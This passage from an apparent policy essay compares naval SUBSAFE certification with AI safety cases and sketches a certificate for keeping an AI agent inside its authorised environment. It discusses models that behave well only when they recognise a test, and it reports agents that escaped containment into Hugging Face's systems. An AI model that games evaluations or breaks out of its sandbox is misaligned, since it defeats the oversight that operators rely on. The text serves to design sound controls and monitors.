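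Regulators could recover some of the lost evidence by requiring companies to keep records of real use and let examiners sample them, since this gives the model no test to recognise. Sampling would be good at finding small, frequent faults, but it would find a rare disaster only after it had happened.

Security services have long experience with people who behave well only when watched. They vary their checks, limit what each person can reach, and set up fake opportunities for misconduct to see who takes them. The naval programmes do a little of this. SUBSAFE's auditors choose components that the yard cannot predict, and Naval Reactors' staff arrive unannounced. But these are precautions against workers who cut corners. Neither programme has had to worry that the equipment itself might behave well only during inspections, as an AI system could.

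This could be a reason to put security agencies in charge. It is also a reason not to copy SUBSAFE, whose certificate assumes that the material being inspected does not deceive inspectors. Both points seem right, but neither is enough to determine which agency should do the job. A civilian body can hire people with security experience, and a security agency that can contain a misbehaving model still has to find out why it misbehaves. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI concluded that the July incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, so better containment alone would have addressed only the security failure.

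Safety engineering and security engineering are also hard to combine. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that the two professions have traditionally made their arguments separately, and that attempts to join those arguments have run into practical difficulties. They think the idea of a "national security safety case" for AI would surprise most safety engineers.

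### What AI researchers have taken from SUBSAFE

Touzet and colleagues are among the few writers on AI who discuss SUBSAFE directly. They compare submarines with nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity and finance, and find that all five combine deterministic analysis with probabilistic risk assessment. In a deterministic analysis, engineers choose a severe event and show that the system survives it, however unlikely the event is. An airliner, for example, must be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. SUBSAFE does not accept probabilistic figures as evidence, so submarine safety relies most heavily on deterministic analysis.

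They want AI developers to use both, and describe one way to do so. Developers would map the steps by which a model could cause harm, independent experts would audit the work, and a regulator would compare the estimated risk with a limit set in advance. A score on a hacking test would be one input to this estimate. They complain that companies now often treat such scores as the estimate itself.

Touzet and colleagues doubt that AI can yet meet a deterministic standard, for three reasons. A general-purpose model can do so many things that nobody can write a complete list of credible accidents. A model may find a way around a rule that looked sound. And nobody can safely stage some of the worst events, such as a real loss of control, to test whether the safeguards work. They therefore call for research on AI systems that engineers could prove safe.

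The paper's account of SUBSAFE is imprecise in places. It describes the three-legged stool as a division among design, materials and fabrication, but the stool divides authority among offices. It also lists fire as a hazard, though SUBSAFE leaves fire to other programmes. Its example of submarine engineers using probabilities concerns conventional submarines, which the US Navy no longer operates. None of this damages the main argument. A bigger problem is the claim that the probability of the most severe harms must be zero, because no certificate can guarantee that. SUBSAFE offers "maximum reasonable assurance", and a deterministic test shows only that a system survives the events somebody thought to include.

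Most AI companies and institutes that want something like a certificate have turned instead to the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear regulators formally introduced it in 1965. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) recommend that developers start producing safety cases now and use them in release decisions, but they admit that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous abilities. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both written safety cases into their policies.

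A safety case suits a technology that nobody fully understands, because the developer can choose whatever evidence fits instead of following a fixed list of rules. That freedom also lets the developer choose badly. Touzet and colleagues argue that an author who sets out to prove a system safe looks for the least evidence that will do so, and may never map the ways the system could fail. They cite Leveson, who thinks safety cases encourage people to notice only supporting evidence and would rather they tried to show that the system is unsafe.

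Feakins and colleagues criticise AI developers for starting safety cases too late. In the industries that invented it, a safety case begins with the first design and continues until the system is scrapped. AI developers tend to write theirs after training, and argue that the model is safe to release because their tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aeroplane is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that test flights are one step among many. They also warn of "paper safety", in which the document confirms a decision that managers have already taken.

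SUBSAFE certifies design, material and fabrication as well as testing, and Sullivan, Iwanowicz and colleagues stress in *Naval sea systems command submarine safety (SUBSAFE) program* that the Navy must then maintain the certification for the submarine's whole life. An AI safety case that rests on tests of the finished model has only the last of these four kinds of evidence, which is also the kind most weakened when a model can tell it is being tested. A developer could supply some of the rest, such as records of the data and rewards used in training. But nobody can yet say which records would show that a model is safe, whereas the Navy knows what properties good steel should have.

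### A certificate for an AI agent

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks left the environment meant to contain them and entered Hugging Face's systems, according to the company's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Observers told Booth that it was the first real case of the kind of loss of control researchers had long feared, although the immediate damage was limited. The incident is a good case for a SUBSAFE-style certificate because the hazard is narrow and resembles flooding, in that something crossed a boundary that should have stopped it.

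For AI, the equivalent of certifying watertightness and recovery from flooding would be certifying that an agent will stay within its authorised environment, and that its operators can notice and stop it if it gets out. The table sets out this hypothetical certificate, with separate columns for the environment and the model.

| Step | The environment | The model inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Holds. Engineers can list the machines, connections, accounts, monitors and off switch | Breaks. Nobody can point to the parts that matter |
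| Requirements | Holds for most items, such as "no outside connection except through this gate" | Breaks. "Does not try to leave" has no specification behind it |
| Objective quality evidence | Partly holds. Settings, drills and attempted connections leave records | Breaks if the model can recognise a test |
| Signatures | Hold inside the company. An outside signer has no legal power to refuse | The same people sign, with much less to go on |
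| Re-entry control | Holds. Any change to the environment opens a record | Breaks. Retraining can change the whole model |

The boundary would need to be wide. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers often cause failures by drawing it around the equipment and forgetting the people and services the equipment depends on. A boundary book for this certificate would therefore include any service that the environment shares with the rest of the company, and the staff who can change its settings. A submarine's book can stay the same for years, but a company's computers change daily, so software would have to keep the book up to date, and somebody would have to check that software.

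If the book is complete, the certificate might have four requirements. First, all traffic passes through one gate, which refuses anything not on a short list. Second, the agent cannot access any password or key that works outside. Third, a monitor that the agent cannot alter records every action, and the run ends if the recording stops. Fourth, an operator can halt every copy of the agent within a minute. An engineer can check each of these without understanding the model.

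Bloomfield and Rushby recommend safeguards of this sort, which they call guards. A reactor's protection system watches a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure and flow, and shuts the reactor down when one goes out of range, without needing a detailed picture of the core. Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of such guards in the company and national AI safety frameworks they examined, which relied mostly on adjusting the model. They criticise this approach for trusting the system that may cause harm to prevent it.

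For evidence, the signers could ask for the gate's settings, the results of attempts to connect from inside, and the times from a surprise halt drill, all collected by someone outside the team. Another person can verify these facts, so they count as objective quality evidence in the Navy's sense. They are weaker evidence than a pressure test, however, because seawater presses on every part of a hull at once, while a tester can only try the routes that he or she has thought of. A capable agent might look for a route that everyone forgot. The company would need skilled attackers, human and AI, to spend weeks trying to get out. Their failure would be useful evidence, although a strict SUBSAFE auditor might class it as expert opinion.

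Three people would then have to agree. The project manager would collect the documents. An engineer who sets the company's isolation rules and does not report to the research managers would act as technical authority. An outside assessor would fill the role of SUBSAFE's safety office. A developer could make the first two appointments immediately. The assessor could sign too, but the company could run the agent without that signature unless a law or contract required it.

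Re-entry control would work well for a model's environment but badly for the model itself. When a shipyard replaces a valve, the rest of the hull stays as it was, so the yard has to certify only what it disturbed. Further training can change a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to the training's purpose. OpenAI's investigation found evidence that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviours behind the incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The behaviour had appeared more than two months earlier. If a reviewer had been required to check the retrained model's conduct during training before anyone put it to work, they might have raised the alarm, provided they knew what to look for.

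The obstacle to retesting is that a model may have become better at recognising tests since the last set, so the examiner would have to keep inventing new ones. Running 30,000 tests would take only 30 hours if each took an hour and a developer ran 1,000 at a time.

The Navy's depth limits for faulty submarines suggest a way to manage the weaknesses in the right-hand column. A developer could run a model that nobody can certify, but only on machines with no physical connection to anything else, and allow it more access as evidence of its safety builds up. This would slow some research, just as depth limits constrain a navy. The certificate would then depend mostly on the environment, which engineers understand, and very little on the model.

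A boundary book works for testing, where the company controls the environment. Once a developer releases an agent, the authorised environment becomes the customer's email, files and code, and the customer decides what the agent can reach. An agent could then do serious harm without leaving its boundary. Each customer would need a boundary book. Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar point when they say that the companies building applications must analyse the hazards. A bank or a hospital might manage this, but most of the millions of people who use these systems would not.
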